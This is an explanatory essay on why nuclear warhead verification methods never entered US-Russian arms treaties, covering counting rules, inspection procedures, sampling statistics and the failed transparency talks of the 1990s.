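# Why warhead verification research never entered a nuclear arms treaty

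## What warhead verification means and what needs explaining

Nuclear warhead verification covers the methods one state uses to check another's statements about how many nuclear warheads it has, where it keeps them, and whether a particular object is a warhead. A warhead is the nuclear explosive device itself, including bombs, and the missile or bomber that carries it is the delivery vehicle. Fuller's *Verification on the Road to Zero* traces American work on the subject back to a field test that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote up in January 1969. Laboratories in the United States and Russia have since built several prototype devices for recognising warheads, but no arms control treaty has used one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

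### Limiting missiles and limiting warheads

For about fifty years, arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mainly limited delivery vehicles. The 1972 SALT I interim agreement barred each side from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed 700.

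Both START treaties also limited warheads (to 6,000, then 1,550), but their counting rules did not always give the actual number. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 US National Academies study on monitoring, notes that the treaty's text defines a warhead as "a unit of account used for counting". New START came closer to the actual number because it counted the reentry vehicles on each missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A reentry vehicle is the casing that brings one warhead back through the atmosphere. New START still counted every bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry as many as 16 to 20.

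No treaty has directly limited stored strategic warheads or Russia's nonstrategic warheads, which are those for shorter-range delivery vehicles. GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, puts the number of strategic warheads the United States and Russia have in storage in the thousands and cites a Pentagon estimate of up to 2,000 Russian nonstrategic warheads. New START lapsed in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported that China was still resisting an American push for a three-way successor that November.

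Treaties focused on missiles for two reasons. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that negotiators mostly wanted to rule out a surprise disarming strike, and a warhead stored in a bunker cannot be used in one. The second reason is that a state can count missiles from space.

Satellites can photograph silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, but they do badly with warheads. They are the core of what treaties call national technical means, the monitoring tools a state can use without the other side's help. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a companion chapter, explains that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads and that ordinary vans could move them. Warheads' radiation is easy to shield, and even without shielding a detector picks it up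 only within about 100 metres. Purpose-built storage bunkers do look distinctive from orbit, so a satellite can show where a state normally keeps its warheads, but not how many a bunker holds or whether a few dozen more sit in a warehouse elsewhere.

Fuller recalls that at the end of the Cold War, some people in arms control circles thought American satellites could verify warhead cuts and suspected officials of stalling. A government study known as the Robinson Committee report ended that belief, and JASON, an independent group of scientific advisers, confirmed its basic findings.

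### Four different tasks

"Verifying warheads" can mean any of four jobs. Treaties have included two of them.

Under both START I and New START, the host (the state whose weapons the inspectors examine) covered the reentry vehicles on its missiles, and inspectors counted the covered objects. A few such visits can be enough to expose cheating. The National Academies give the example of a country that declares 500 missiles with four warheads each and secretly loads eight on 100 of them. A missile picked at random has a four-in-five chance of carrying the declared four, so the chance that ten picks all miss the cheating is roughly 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. Ten inspections therefore catch it about 90 percent of the time, and twenty about 99 percent. However, the procedure does not establish that the covered objects are nuclear.

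Sometimes the count comes out too high because one of the shapes is a decoy or a package of instruments. Both treaties allowed the host to use a radiation measurement to show that the extra object is not nuclear. Plutonium emits neutrons, so a neutron detector that registers nothing unusual is good evidence that there is no plutonium, unless the host has shielded the plutonium. Placing a weak neutron source on the far side of the object can reveal shielding, which would absorb the neutrons on their way through. Highly enriched uranium, the other bomb material, emits very few neutrons, so a detector alone could miss a weapon made only of that. Inspectors under the INF Treaty of 1987 used neutron readings for a different purpose, to tell a permitted Soviet missile with one warhead from a banned one with three, and they took it for granted that the payload was nuclear.

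Warhead authentication means confirming that an object the host calls a warhead really is one. No treaty has included it. Under a treaty that only limits warhead numbers, a host gains little by passing off junk as a warhead, since every fake counts toward its own limit. But if a treaty requires dismantlement, a host could hand over dummies and keep the real warheads hidden. For this reason the National Academies thought the elaborate measuring methods better suited to warheads on their way to dismantlement than to routine checks on a declared stockpile. Two governments could in principle agree to count every stored warhead by serial number without authenticating any of them, so the lack of an accepted measuring device cannot by itself explain why they never did.

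No treaty has defined a warhead with much precision, so it is also somewhat unclear what inspectors would be confirming. Fuller proposes "any compact configuration containing a significant amount of fissile material" as a definition for a world with almost no warheads left. He thinks this is probably too loose while hundreds remain.

The last task is to verify completeness, meaning that the declared stockpile is the whole stockpile. Random sampling cannot do this, because inspectors can only sample from the list the host gives them. No treaty limiting US or Russian arsenals has attempted it. The best precedent is South Africa, which secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. After the government disclosed the weapons program in 1993, it let the International Atomic Energy Agency visit any relevant site, interview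 former staff and read the production records. The inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day. According to the National Academies, the result agreed with the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, about 5 percent.

That was a very small programme whose owner had already given it up. The 2005 study cites an official US estimate of Russia's warheads that could be off by as much as 5,000 either way. Fuller sees no good technical answer to warheads hidden at undeclared sites. A device that recognises warheads does not help much, since somebody has to find the warhead first.

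### How a device could recognise a warhead

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off neutrons and gamma rays that a detector can measure from a few metres away. The gamma rays can reveal information about a weapon's materials and internal layout, which its owner keeps secret. Most of the research has gone into getting a useful answer from the measurement without revealing anything else.

An attribute is a general property that inspectors would expect of any warhead or warhead component of a given class. Plutonium mass is the simplest example. A device counts neutrons that arrive singly, in pairs and in threes, which indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. A gamma-ray reading gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The device calculates the plutonium mass from these two measurements, then lights a green lamp if the mass exceeds 0.5 kilograms and a red one if it does not.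 The United States chose that threshold for a prototype meant to check pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, on their way into a Russian storage facility at Mayak. According to the National Academies, it is probably well below what an average pit contains. A low threshold reveals little about the design and keeps genuine items from failing, but it also makes it easier for a host to pass off a cheap dummy.

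A template is a stored radiation signature of a reference warhead, and the device compares each new object with it. A gamma-ray spectrum can have more than two dozen peaks, whose heights depend on what the weapon contains and how its parts are arranged. This makes a template much harder to fool than a short list of attributes, and it can also distinguish one type of warhead from another. But if the host supplies a fake as the reference, every matching fake will pass. Fuller proposes that inspectors pick several warheads at random from deployed missiles, watch their removal and take the reference signature from those. A host that kept dummies on its deployed missiles would give up part of its own deterrent. The template is also secret and has to be stored between inspections. One proposal is to keep it in a safe with two combinations, one for each side.

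Both approaches normally need an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures that takes in the classified measurement and releases only an agreed answer. In the Mayak prototype, shielded enclosures held the detectors and computers, the memory kept nothing once the power was off, and a monitoring circuit checked for unauthorised access. The only output was a set of red and green lamps. In the plutonium example, the exact mass stays inside the barrier and the inspector learns only that it is above half a kilogram.

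The host and the inspector then need different assurances about the box. Certification assures the host that it is safe to operate near a warhead and contains no hidden transmitter or memory. Equipment authentication assures the inspector that the green lamp works as intended and that no concealed switch turns it green on command. This is different from warhead authentication, though the literature often calls both "authentication".

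The two conflict over custody of the device. A joint working group of the US Defense and Energy Departments, set up in late 1998, included "host supply" among its design requirements, meaning that the host is the last to hold the device privately before it is used on a warhead. The inspector must then determine whether the host altered it during that time. To help with this, the host could build several identical units and let the inspector choose one for the inspection and another to take apart. Either side could also bring harmless objects to test the device on. Fuller, writing around 2010, still called authentication the major unresolved issue with information barriers.

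### Five explanations and what each predicts

Why has none of this entered a treaty? There are five main candidates, and each predicts something different about the negotiating record.

If immature technology was the obstacle, we would expect negotiators to have asked for warhead checks and their own scientists to have told them that no device could do them. We would also expect interest to have grown as the devices improved. Fuller gives this view some support, since he wrote that very few devices had got past the prototype stage and expected governments to be reluctant to base a treaty on unproven ones. Mayhew and colleagues, writing in 2026, call the technology only "somewhat mature". But the lack of negotiations may also partly explain why the technology is immature. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that develops the equipment, told GAO that they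 cannot finish developing a device until negotiators settle how inspectors would use it.

If low demand is the explanation, the record should be thinner, with negotiators seldom asking for warhead verification and writing limits they could check without measuring a warhead. Fuller writes that verification so far has in many respects been "for practice", since each side kept an arsenal large enough to make imperfect checks tolerable. Mayhew and colleagues similarly argue that 10 percent of 4,000 warheads matters far less than 10 percent of 100. On this view, demand should rise as arsenals shrink. A serious, repeated request made while both arsenals were still large would be evidence against it.

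A narrower explanation is that secrecy law was the obstacle. The United States puts information on weapon design and nuclear material production in a special legal category, Restricted Data. If that explanation is right, there should be cases in which both governments wanted a measurement, had the equipment, and then stopped or waited years for legal authority. Measurements that revealed nothing classified should have gone ahead without much trouble.

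If the problem was distrust of equipment, one would expect talks to have reached the details of a device and then stalled over who would build it, keep it and be allowed to open it. One would also expect negotiators to have preferred crude methods, such as covers and visual inspection, even where electronics would work better. Some people GAO interviewed, including two former officials involved in past treaty negotiations, said Russia has historically been averse to using technology for verification.

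If poor relations between Washington and Moscow kept warhead checks out of treaties, the two sides should have come closer to agreeing on them when relations were good than when they were bad. The 1990s are the obvious test. If a decade of summits and joint laboratory work produced no such checks, poor relations cannot be the whole explanation, though they could still account for much of the period since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

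Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one can hide another. Somebody has to request a warhead check before a scientist can call it impossible, a lawyer can forbid it or the other side can refuse the equipment. If hardly anyone asked, the record will contain few legal refusals or disputes over equipment, even if the law would have forbidden the checks or the other side would have rejected the devices. Conversely, officials who expect lawyers to object may never raise the idea, and the files will then show low demand where the real cause was secrecy law. The most informative cases are therefore the ones in which a government did ask.

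## What inspectors were allowed to check under past treaties

Treaty texts offer some evidence of how much governments wanted to verify warheads, because a government that badly wanted to would normally try to write the right to do so into the inspection rules. The evidence is imperfect because a finished text contains only what both sides accepted, not requests that one side made and the other refused. But it does show which limits the two governments chose. With one partial exception, checking those limits did not require measuring a warhead.

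### SALT and the INF Treaty

The 1972 SALT I agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Mayhew and colleagues note that each side checked the other only with national technical means, such as satellites, so there were no inspectors or inspection instruments. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, came slightly closer to limiting warheads. Within an overall ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles, it capped launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads at 1,200. Each side was again to check the other only by national technical means.

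The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it allowed each side's inspectors onto the other's bases. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty did not require either side to destroy any warheads, and each side kept the warheads it removed from its missiles. In December 1989 the two governments settled the practical details in a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. Under it, the Soviet Union would blow up the front section of each SS-20 missile "minus nuclear warhead devices", and the United States would cut the front section of its cruise missiles in two, also without the warhead devices.

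Inspectors could measure and weigh missiles and watch their destruction. They also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. At Votkinsk, in the Urals, the Americans had CargoScan, a system for X-raying missiles in their railcars as they left. In March 1990 a missile left the plant during a dispute over the scanner, an episode that Lifflander (2015) calls a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The Soviets had the right to install an imager at the American plant in Magna, Utah, but the two governments agreed to do without one for the time being. To install one later, the Soviets would first have to show that its design prevented it from imaging parts of a missile that both sides had placed off limits.

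### Neutron measurements on the SS-25

The partial exception arose because inspectors could not tell two Soviet missiles apart from the outside. The Soviet Union planned to turn some bases for the SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads, into bases for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The SS-25 had a range of about 10,500 kilometres, so the INF Treaty did not cover it. It travelled in a sealed canister on a road vehicle, and American negotiators worried that such a canister could conceal an SS-20. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of a history of the INF inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the negotiators argued that only the number of warheads distinguished the two systems. After "considerable discussion", the Soviet side agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming out of the canister.

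In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and took benchmark neutron readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed. On later visits to converted bases, inspectors measured each canister from the outside. If the reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the missile passed; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. At the end, inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened regardless of its reading. If the warheads were similar, the SS-20's three should give off roughly three times as many neutrons as the SS-25's one, so even this loose tolerance could distinguish the two missiles.

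This was in effect a crude template. It needed no information barrier, because both sides recorded the readings and plotted them together.

FAS does not discuss why Moscow accepted neutron readings, but the treaty's terms suggest an explanation. The treaty banned the SS-20 outright, so even one hidden missile would have been a violation. The obvious alternative was to open the canisters of the SS-25, a new missile that the treaty did not limit. With neutron readings, far fewer canisters had to be opened. The readings also revealed little, since the Americans already knew that the SS-25 had one warhead.

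Under the memorandum, the inspecting side brought three detectors into the country, and the host chose one to buy and study for 30 days before deciding whether to allow the model. The host's experts could partly dismantle the other two, as long as they did not damage them. Afterwards the detectors stayed in tamper-proof containers in a storeroom that neither side could open alone. So by 1989 the two governments had agreed on how to handle a radiation detector that neither fully trusted the other with, although a neutron counter is much simpler to examine than a computer that processes secret measurements.

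A Sandia National Laboratories conference paper, *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, points out that this was the only verification provision in the treaty that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components, and suggests that future treaties might need similar measurements. Later treaties kept the neutron detector but used it for a more limited purpose.

### START I and the Moscow Treaty

START I gave each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads, listed in an accompanying memorandum, according to Article III in the copy of the treaty published by Equipo Nizkor. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, explains that these numbers were based on what each type had carried in flight tests. For new types, a formula also took account of throw-weight, the load a missile can lift. American analysts worked out the Soviet total by counting the missiles of each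 type from orbit and multiplying by the fixed number. Fifty missiles of a type listed at ten warheads counted as 500, whatever they actually carried. Mobile missiles are hard to count from space, so START I kept the permanent watch at the factory gate. It also banned the encryption of flight-test data, because the warhead numbers depended on those tests.

Under START I, inspectors looked at the front ends of missiles, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that they checked only that a missile did not carry more warheads than the number attributed to its type, so a missile listed at ten and carrying six would pass. The procedures were already close to those used later. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed inspectors to watch the rim of the silo continuously to make sure nobody removed a reentry vehicle before they saw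 the missile. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists a neutron detector among the equipment. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* shows that the INF arrangement allowing the host to buy or examine a sample detector first also carried over.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, also known as SORT, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and set no limit on launchers. It had no warhead checks of its own and no common rule for counting warheads. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia left stored bomber weapons out of its count. START I inspections continued alongside the Moscow Treaty until START I expired in December 2009.

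### A New START inspection

New START limited the number of warheads actually on missiles and allowed inspections to check compliance. Each side could have 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. Under Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as a warhead. According to the Arms Control Association, conventional warheads on long-range missiles also counted toward the limit. Inspectors therefore did not need to know whether a reentry vehicle held a nuclear weapon.

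The two sides exchanged figures on their warheads and delivery vehicles twice a year. In 2022, according to GAO, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed delivery vehicles, one warhead below the limit. Each side could carry out ten inspections a year at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight more at sites that held only nondeployed ones.

Before inspecting a missile base under New START, the inspecting country gave 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without saying where it would go. After landing, the team had four hours to name the base, and the host then had up to 24 hours to get the inspectors there. The host could not use that time to rearrange the base, because New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required it to restrict activity there within one hour of learning the choice. From then on, no missile could leave, no closed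 silo door could be opened, and nobody could start adding or removing reentry vehicles.

At the base, the host gave the inspectors a list showing how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile. If it was in a silo, they used a satellite receiver to check that it was the right silo. The host then prepared the missile's front section for viewing, usually out of the inspectors' sight. Meanwhile, the inspectors watched the exits or sealed them, and looked inside any vehicle or room that might hold a second front section. They could measure a hard cover before it went over a reentry vehicle, presumably to check that it could not hide two reentry vehicles. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away.

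Inspectors mostly used simple tools, including tape measures, magnetic compasses, flashlights, pocket calculators and tamper-proof seals. The host supplied the camera and satellite receivers, and one of its escorts took the photographs. The host could impound any item it thought could do something unrelated to the inspection.

The neutron detector came out only if there was an extra shape that the host said was not nuclear. The host had to satisfy the inspectors about such an object, but it was free to decide whether to use the detector to do so. The procedure in the annex went as follows:

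1. The host's escort measured the natural neutron background twice, at least 50 metres from the missile, and took the average.
2. The inspectors calculated a comparison number, which was the background plus four times its square root. If the background was 100 counts, the comparison number was 100 + 4 × 10 = 140.
3. The escort placed the detector where the inspectors asked, between seven centimetres and two metres from the object, and took two more readings.
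4. If the average of those readings was no higher than the comparison number, the inspectors recorded that the object was non-nuclear.

The standard deviation of a random count is about its square root, which puts the threshold about four standard deviations above background. A harmless object's reading would almost never exceed it by chance. If a reading did exceed it, the inspectors recorded that in their report, but under the annex no reading could lead to a finding that the object was a warhead.

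### How sampling deters cheating

Ten inspections a year is not many for a force of several hundred missiles. GAO describes them as spot checks, meant to make it risky for the host to falsify its declarations. For example, if a base has 30 missiles and the host has put extra warheads on three of them, an inspector who picks one missile at random has a 10 percent chance of finding an overloaded one. The chance that ten such inspections all miss is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance of catching at least one is about 65 percent.

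This calculation assumes that inspectors choose at random, that the host cannot guess the choice or unload the missile in time, and that an extra warhead is always visible under its cover. It also assumes that each pick is independent and has the same one-in-ten chance. That would be true if the ten inspections went to ten bases with the same pattern of cheating, or if inspectors kept returning to one base and could pick the same missile twice. If they returned to one base but never picked the same missile twice, the figure would rise to about 72 percent.

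The most important assumption is that cheating is spread evenly across the bases. If all three overloaded missiles were instead at one of ten equally sized bases, and the inspectors didn't know which, each inspection would have a 1 percent chance of success. A full year of inspections would have only about a 10 percent chance.

So sampling is poor at finding a small amount of cheating in one place, but cheating on that scale adds little to a country's force. Putting three extra warheads on each of three missiles adds only nine to a force of 1,550. To increase its force by a tenth, a country would have to put three extra warheads on each of about 50 missiles. That would be similar to the National Academies' example, in which ten inspections are very likely to find an overloaded missile.

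### What the treaties left out

New START counted each bomber as one warhead by convention. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would usually have found none to count. The U.S. Department of Defense says the treaty used this rule because armed bombers are no longer kept on alert. Fifty bombers that could each carry 16 weapons would count as 50 warheads, although they could carry 800 in total.

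The rule also makes it harder to say how much the treaty reduced warhead numbers. The State Department's fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* put the new ceiling 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's. But New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that a country already near 1,700 warheads, the bottom of the Moscow range, would have to remove only about 150 and, because of the bomber rule, might not have to remove any.

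Neither START treaty tracked a warhead once it was off its launcher, as the Arms Control Association notes, so a country could meet its limit by moving warheads from missiles to a nearby bunker, where inspectors had no right to go and count them. Both treaties had rules for eliminating missiles, launchers and bombers, and inspectors could check the results, but neither required anyone to dismantle a warhead.

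According to GAO, when senators asked during ratification why New START left out nonstrategic warheads, the Secretary of State answered that including them would have made negotiations much longer, and START I had already expired. That answer was about time and priorities, not instruments. It fits the low-demand explanation, although officials might also cite time pressure if they expected Moscow to refuse.

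### Was the warhead count too weak?

Some American critics thought New START could not verify even the little it counted. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* listed twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START I and argued that very little of that system had survived intact. Smith, who had analysed the treaty's verification for the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a more detailed case.

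His first complaint is that the sample is too small. Ten inspections a year cover 2 to 3 percent of the force, or 20 to 30 percent over ten years. Inspectors could not infer that the whole force was over the 1,550-warhead limit if they found one missile with more warheads than Russia had declared, or that it was under the limit if every missile they inspected matched the list.

New START's supporters replied that START I had never verified the actual number of warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, called the change from counting attributed warheads to counting actual ones New START's most important innovation. The Union of Concerned Scientists also considered it a significant gain in knowledge of the Russian arsenal, because inspectors were now comparing a particular missile with its declaration.

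Smith is right about the single discrepancy but goes too far in dismissing the clean record. If 3 percent of the force had been wrong throughout, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that 100 randomly chosen missiles would all match their declarations. A clean record is therefore substantial evidence, though not proof, that fewer were wrong, provided the choices were really random. Smith also writes that the inspections used radiation sensors to try to verify the warhead limit, but the annex did not permit that use.

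Smith's second complaint is stronger. START I counted the warheads a missile could carry, while New START counted those it actually carried. A country could therefore legally test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one, and store the rest to load back on in a crisis. Smith cites an estimate that Russia could add about a third to its missile warheads this way, and the United States more. He reports that American intelligence agencies thought Russia was more likely to prepare for this legal route than to cheat on the limit. Better counting on deployed missiles would not have helped, since the spare warheads were in bunkers the treaty did not cover. Having so many spares also made an exact count of the warheads on missiles less useful.

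Smith was deeply suspicious of Russia and thought the existing checks were far too weak, but he did not ask for inspectors to visit the bunkers or for a device that could recognise a warhead. For strategic missiles, he asked for the return of START I's counting rules, along with open flight-test data and inspectors at the factory gate. These are all checks on missiles that don't require anyone to measure a warhead.

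## The negotiations of the 1990s on warhead transparency

Smith's proposals did not cover the storage bunkers, but in the 1990s the two governments discussed the warheads inside them. Between September 1994 and March 1997, their presidents promised in three written statements to be more open about warhead stockpiles. The last statement also covered the destruction of warheads, but none of the promises became an agreement.

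### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home most of the nonstrategic warheads it kept abroad and take those on surface ships ashore. Mikhail Gorbachev made a matching announcement in October, and Boris Yeltsin extended it in January 1992. According to the Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev's *Transparency and security in Russian–US nuclear relations*, Moscow promised to eliminate all its warheads for artillery, landmines and short-range land-based missiles, half of those for air-defence missiles and tactical aircraft, and a third of those taken off ships. In testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Military Implications of START I and START II* (1992), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel estimated the total at about 15,000, which is more than both sides' START I limits combined.

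Neither government signed a treaty, handed over figures or admitted inspectors. Pikayev writes that the main aim was to get Soviet warheads into secure storage in Russia while the Soviet Union was breaking up. Demand for verification was low, mainly because a verified agreement would have taken much longer, and officials who feared theft presumably cared more about securing the warheads quickly than about counting them exactly.

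Russia later denied accusations that it was redeploying weapons it had promised to withdraw. The National Academies trace the dispute to the lack of a formal agreement, detailed data or any means of checking. The two sides also meant different things by "destroy". Von Hippel told the senators that the Bush administration wanted to keep the option of making new warheads from the recovered material, while American law made aid to Russia conditional on Russia giving up that option.

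Under a 1992 agreement with Russia, Ukraine could send three-man teams to watch Russian plants dismantle warheads removed from Ukrainian territory. According to Bukharin and Luongo (1999), in *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency*, the observers were to follow the work step by step, including the removal of the nuclear charge. They had to be officers with practical experience of nuclear munitions. They had probably served in the Soviet forces, so Russia had much less to hide from them than from Americans. An American official said in August 1992 that the arrangement appeared to be working smoothly. Inspectors could evidently watch a dismantlement without any special device if the host did not mind what they saw.

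### The Senate's condition on START I

American officials had long argued that they could not verify the elimination of warheads. During the debate on the INF Treaty, Reagan administration officials told senators that verification would mean sharing too much about warhead design. By 1992 many in Congress were more worried about what would happen to the Soviet warheads. Senator Sam Nunn opened the Armed Services Committee's hearing on 4 August by pointing out that neither START I nor the planned START II required either side to "eliminate a single nuclear warhead".

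Senator Joseph Biden proposed a condition that, in connection with any further agreement on strategic arms, the president "shall seek an appropriate arrangement" to monitor the number of warheads in each country's stockpile and the facilities that could produce significant amounts of fissile material. The arrangement was to include reciprocal inspections and exchanges of data. The Senate adopted the condition as part of its approval of START I, which passed by 93 votes to 6 on 1 October 1992, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992).

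The condition required the president only to seek an arrangement, not to obtain one. According to the National Academies, it was taken to apply to a future START III because the START II talks were nearly over. START II, which Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, did not cover stored warheads.

Robert Gallucci, an assistant secretary of state, gave the administration's objections at the August hearing. He feared that new demands would delay START II or even unravel it. The administration was also still studying whether inspections could be reconciled with the Atomic Energy Act, the law that protects weapon design information. Gallucci accepted that the two sides could probably devise acceptable checks on declared weapons, but he said that any checks that kept designs secret would be "woefully inadequate" for making sure that each side had declared all its weapons.

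Moscow seemed more willing at this stage. In February 1992 Foreign Minister Andrei Kozyrev proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers exchange data on the number and types of their warheads, their fissile material and their weapons plants. "The problem is that the President has not been seeking such agreements," von Hippel told the committee. He thought negotiations would not be difficult, because Russia had already said yes. He was hardly neutral, having spent five years as a scientist on a joint project with Soviet colleagues, and he badly underestimated how hard it would be to get from a general offer to an actual list of figures. But he was right that the White House was holding back in 1992. Bukharin and Luongo also conclude that the executive branch took no interest in warhead dismantlement until Bill Clinton took office.

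Low demand in the White House is thus the best explanation for why warhead verification research stayed out of treaties in this period. Questions about secrecy law came up but went unanswered, and nobody had yet asked for a measurement that the law could forbid.

### The talks of 1994 and 1995

Clinton's officials asked Russia for warhead transparency. According to the National Academies, they wanted to meet the Biden condition in time for START III, make it easier to give Russia money for securing its weapons, and win support for extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. At a summit in January 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin adopted the goal of making nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible. In March the two governments agreed in principle to inspect each other's stocks of plutonium from dismantled weapons, and a joint working group began meeting in May.

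In December 1994 the United States presented a paper proposing a set of measures. *Status of the United States-Russian Federation safeguards, transparency and irreversibility (STI) initiative*, a 1996 US Energy Department paper, lists five measures, which had reached very different stages when the talks ended.

| Measure | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for cooperation | Let the two governments exchange classified information, as American law required | They broadly agreed how to protect the information but never finished the text |
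| Stockpile data exchange | Give each side figures on the other's warheads and fissile material | Washington presented a draft, which Russia declined to discuss |
| Spot checks | Test some of the declared figures | Negotiations did not begin |
| Mutual reciprocal inspections | Confirm that a sealed container holds a component like those in warheads | Experts demonstrated methods but did not settle the procedure |
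| Limited chain of custody | Use tags and seals to follow warheads into dismantlement and the material out | Discussions never reached specifics |

The experts made the most progress on inspecting components. In November 1994 they met at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, to try a detector that recorded only a narrow band of the gamma rays from plutonium. Inspectors could use this band to tell whether the plutonium was weapon-grade and to calculate the minimum amount that could produce the reading. To show that the object was like a pit, they would also have needed a neutron count and a gamma-ray scan of its shape and size. The Russians and Americans could not agree on how many of these measurements to make.

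On 10 May 1995 the presidents issued a statement, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995). They promised to negotiate a regular exchange of "detailed information on aggregate stockpiles of nuclear warheads", monitoring of stored material from dismantled weapons, and other measures to increase confidence in the declarations of fissile material. They promised no such measures for the warhead figures, so each side would have had to take the other's number largely on trust. They undertook only to "examine and seek to define" ways of extending cooperation to further stages of eliminating warheads. Neither side would hand over information until the arrangements were in force.

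The United States then specified the detailed information it wanted: current totals of warheads and fissile material, the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1980, and the amount of fissile material produced each year since 1970. Bukharin and Luongo date the proposal to January 1995, and according to the National Academies, the United States presented a formal draft in June. Russia would not discuss it. James Goodby, the American chair of the working group, recalled that some of the Russians seemed to find the list well beyond what they were ready to consider.

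The request would have required more of Russia than of the United States. In June 1994 the United States had published the number of warheads it had retired or dismantled in every year since 1945, so part of its side of the exchange would have revealed nothing new. Russia had published no such figures, and Bukharin and Luongo write that it also lacked the money to calculate its own fissile material totals.

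In the autumn of 1995, after an internal review, the Russian government stopped all the talks.

### Russian secrecy or American indifference?

Participants and outside observers gave Bukharin and Luongo several reasons for the collapse. On the Russian side, they cited the approaching presidential election, poor coordination between ministries, a lack of interest at the atomic energy ministry and resistance from the Federal Security Service. On the American side, they cited inconsistent attention from senior officials. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords* reported that American officials suspected recent personnel changes in Moscow were to blame.

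There is plenty of evidence that secrecy mattered. The security services were reportedly still unhappy that American scientists had measured a Soviet warhead on a ship in 1989. Russia also turned down an American proposal for unclassified visits to one dismantlement plant in each country, although journalists had already been offered tours of the American plant. The Communist-dominated Russian parliament regarded transparency as a cover for spying.

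American secrecy law only partly explains why the talks failed. Negotiating the legal agreement on sharing classified information held up the rest, and the experts thought that both the data exchange and the plutonium inspections depended on it. Checks on highly enriched uranium components could be done without classified information, and specialists demonstrated them in 1996, after the main talks had collapsed, on reciprocal visits to plants at Oak Ridge and Tomsk. One would expect this if the law was an obstacle. But a gap in American legal authority cannot explain why Russia stopped everything at once.

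The other view is that Washington never offered Russia much reason to continue. According to Bukharin and Luongo, Moscow mainly wanted to eliminate the American "hedge", a reserve of warheads that the United States decided in 1994 to keep so that it could load them back onto its missiles and bombers. They calculated that under START II the hedge would likely be 2,644 warheads, on top of about 3,500 deployed. Of these, 1,000 would fit on 500 Minuteman missiles, each carrying one warhead with room for two more, and 1,008 on 336 Trident missiles, each carrying five with room for three more. The rest would be spare bombs and cruise missiles for aircraft. If START III cut the deployed force to 2,000, the hedge would still be about 2,270, and the United States could more than double its deployed force by loading those warheads.

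The executive branch unanimously supported keeping the hedge. It wanted transparency to provide information about Russia's nonstrategic warheads, which estimates put at between 5,700 and about 20,000. At a workshop in Washington in November 1998, some of the American participants suggested a trade in which each side would reduce the stockpile that worried the other. The Russian participants replied that Moscow would want NATO to promise not to put nuclear weapons in its new member states, and would want the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from Europe.

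Congress also had little enthusiasm for warhead transparency after Republicans won control of it in 1994. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the energy secretary in 1997 that warhead dismantlement would be "completely unverifiable". He argued that Russia would replace its old warheads with new ones while the United States paid to destroy the old ones.

The Russian government ended the talks, so its secrecy better explains their immediate failure than the American hedge does. The hedge helps explain why nobody powerful in Moscow defended the talks, because a general or minister who accepted the American list would have revealed the size of Russia's stockpile and still faced the same American reserve. Poor relations do not explain the failure, since the two presidents were meeting regularly and issuing friendly statements. Immature or distrusted equipment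 does not explain it either, because the talks broke down over figures on paper before anyone had to choose a device for inspecting warheads.

### Mayak, the Trilateral Initiative and the uranium deal

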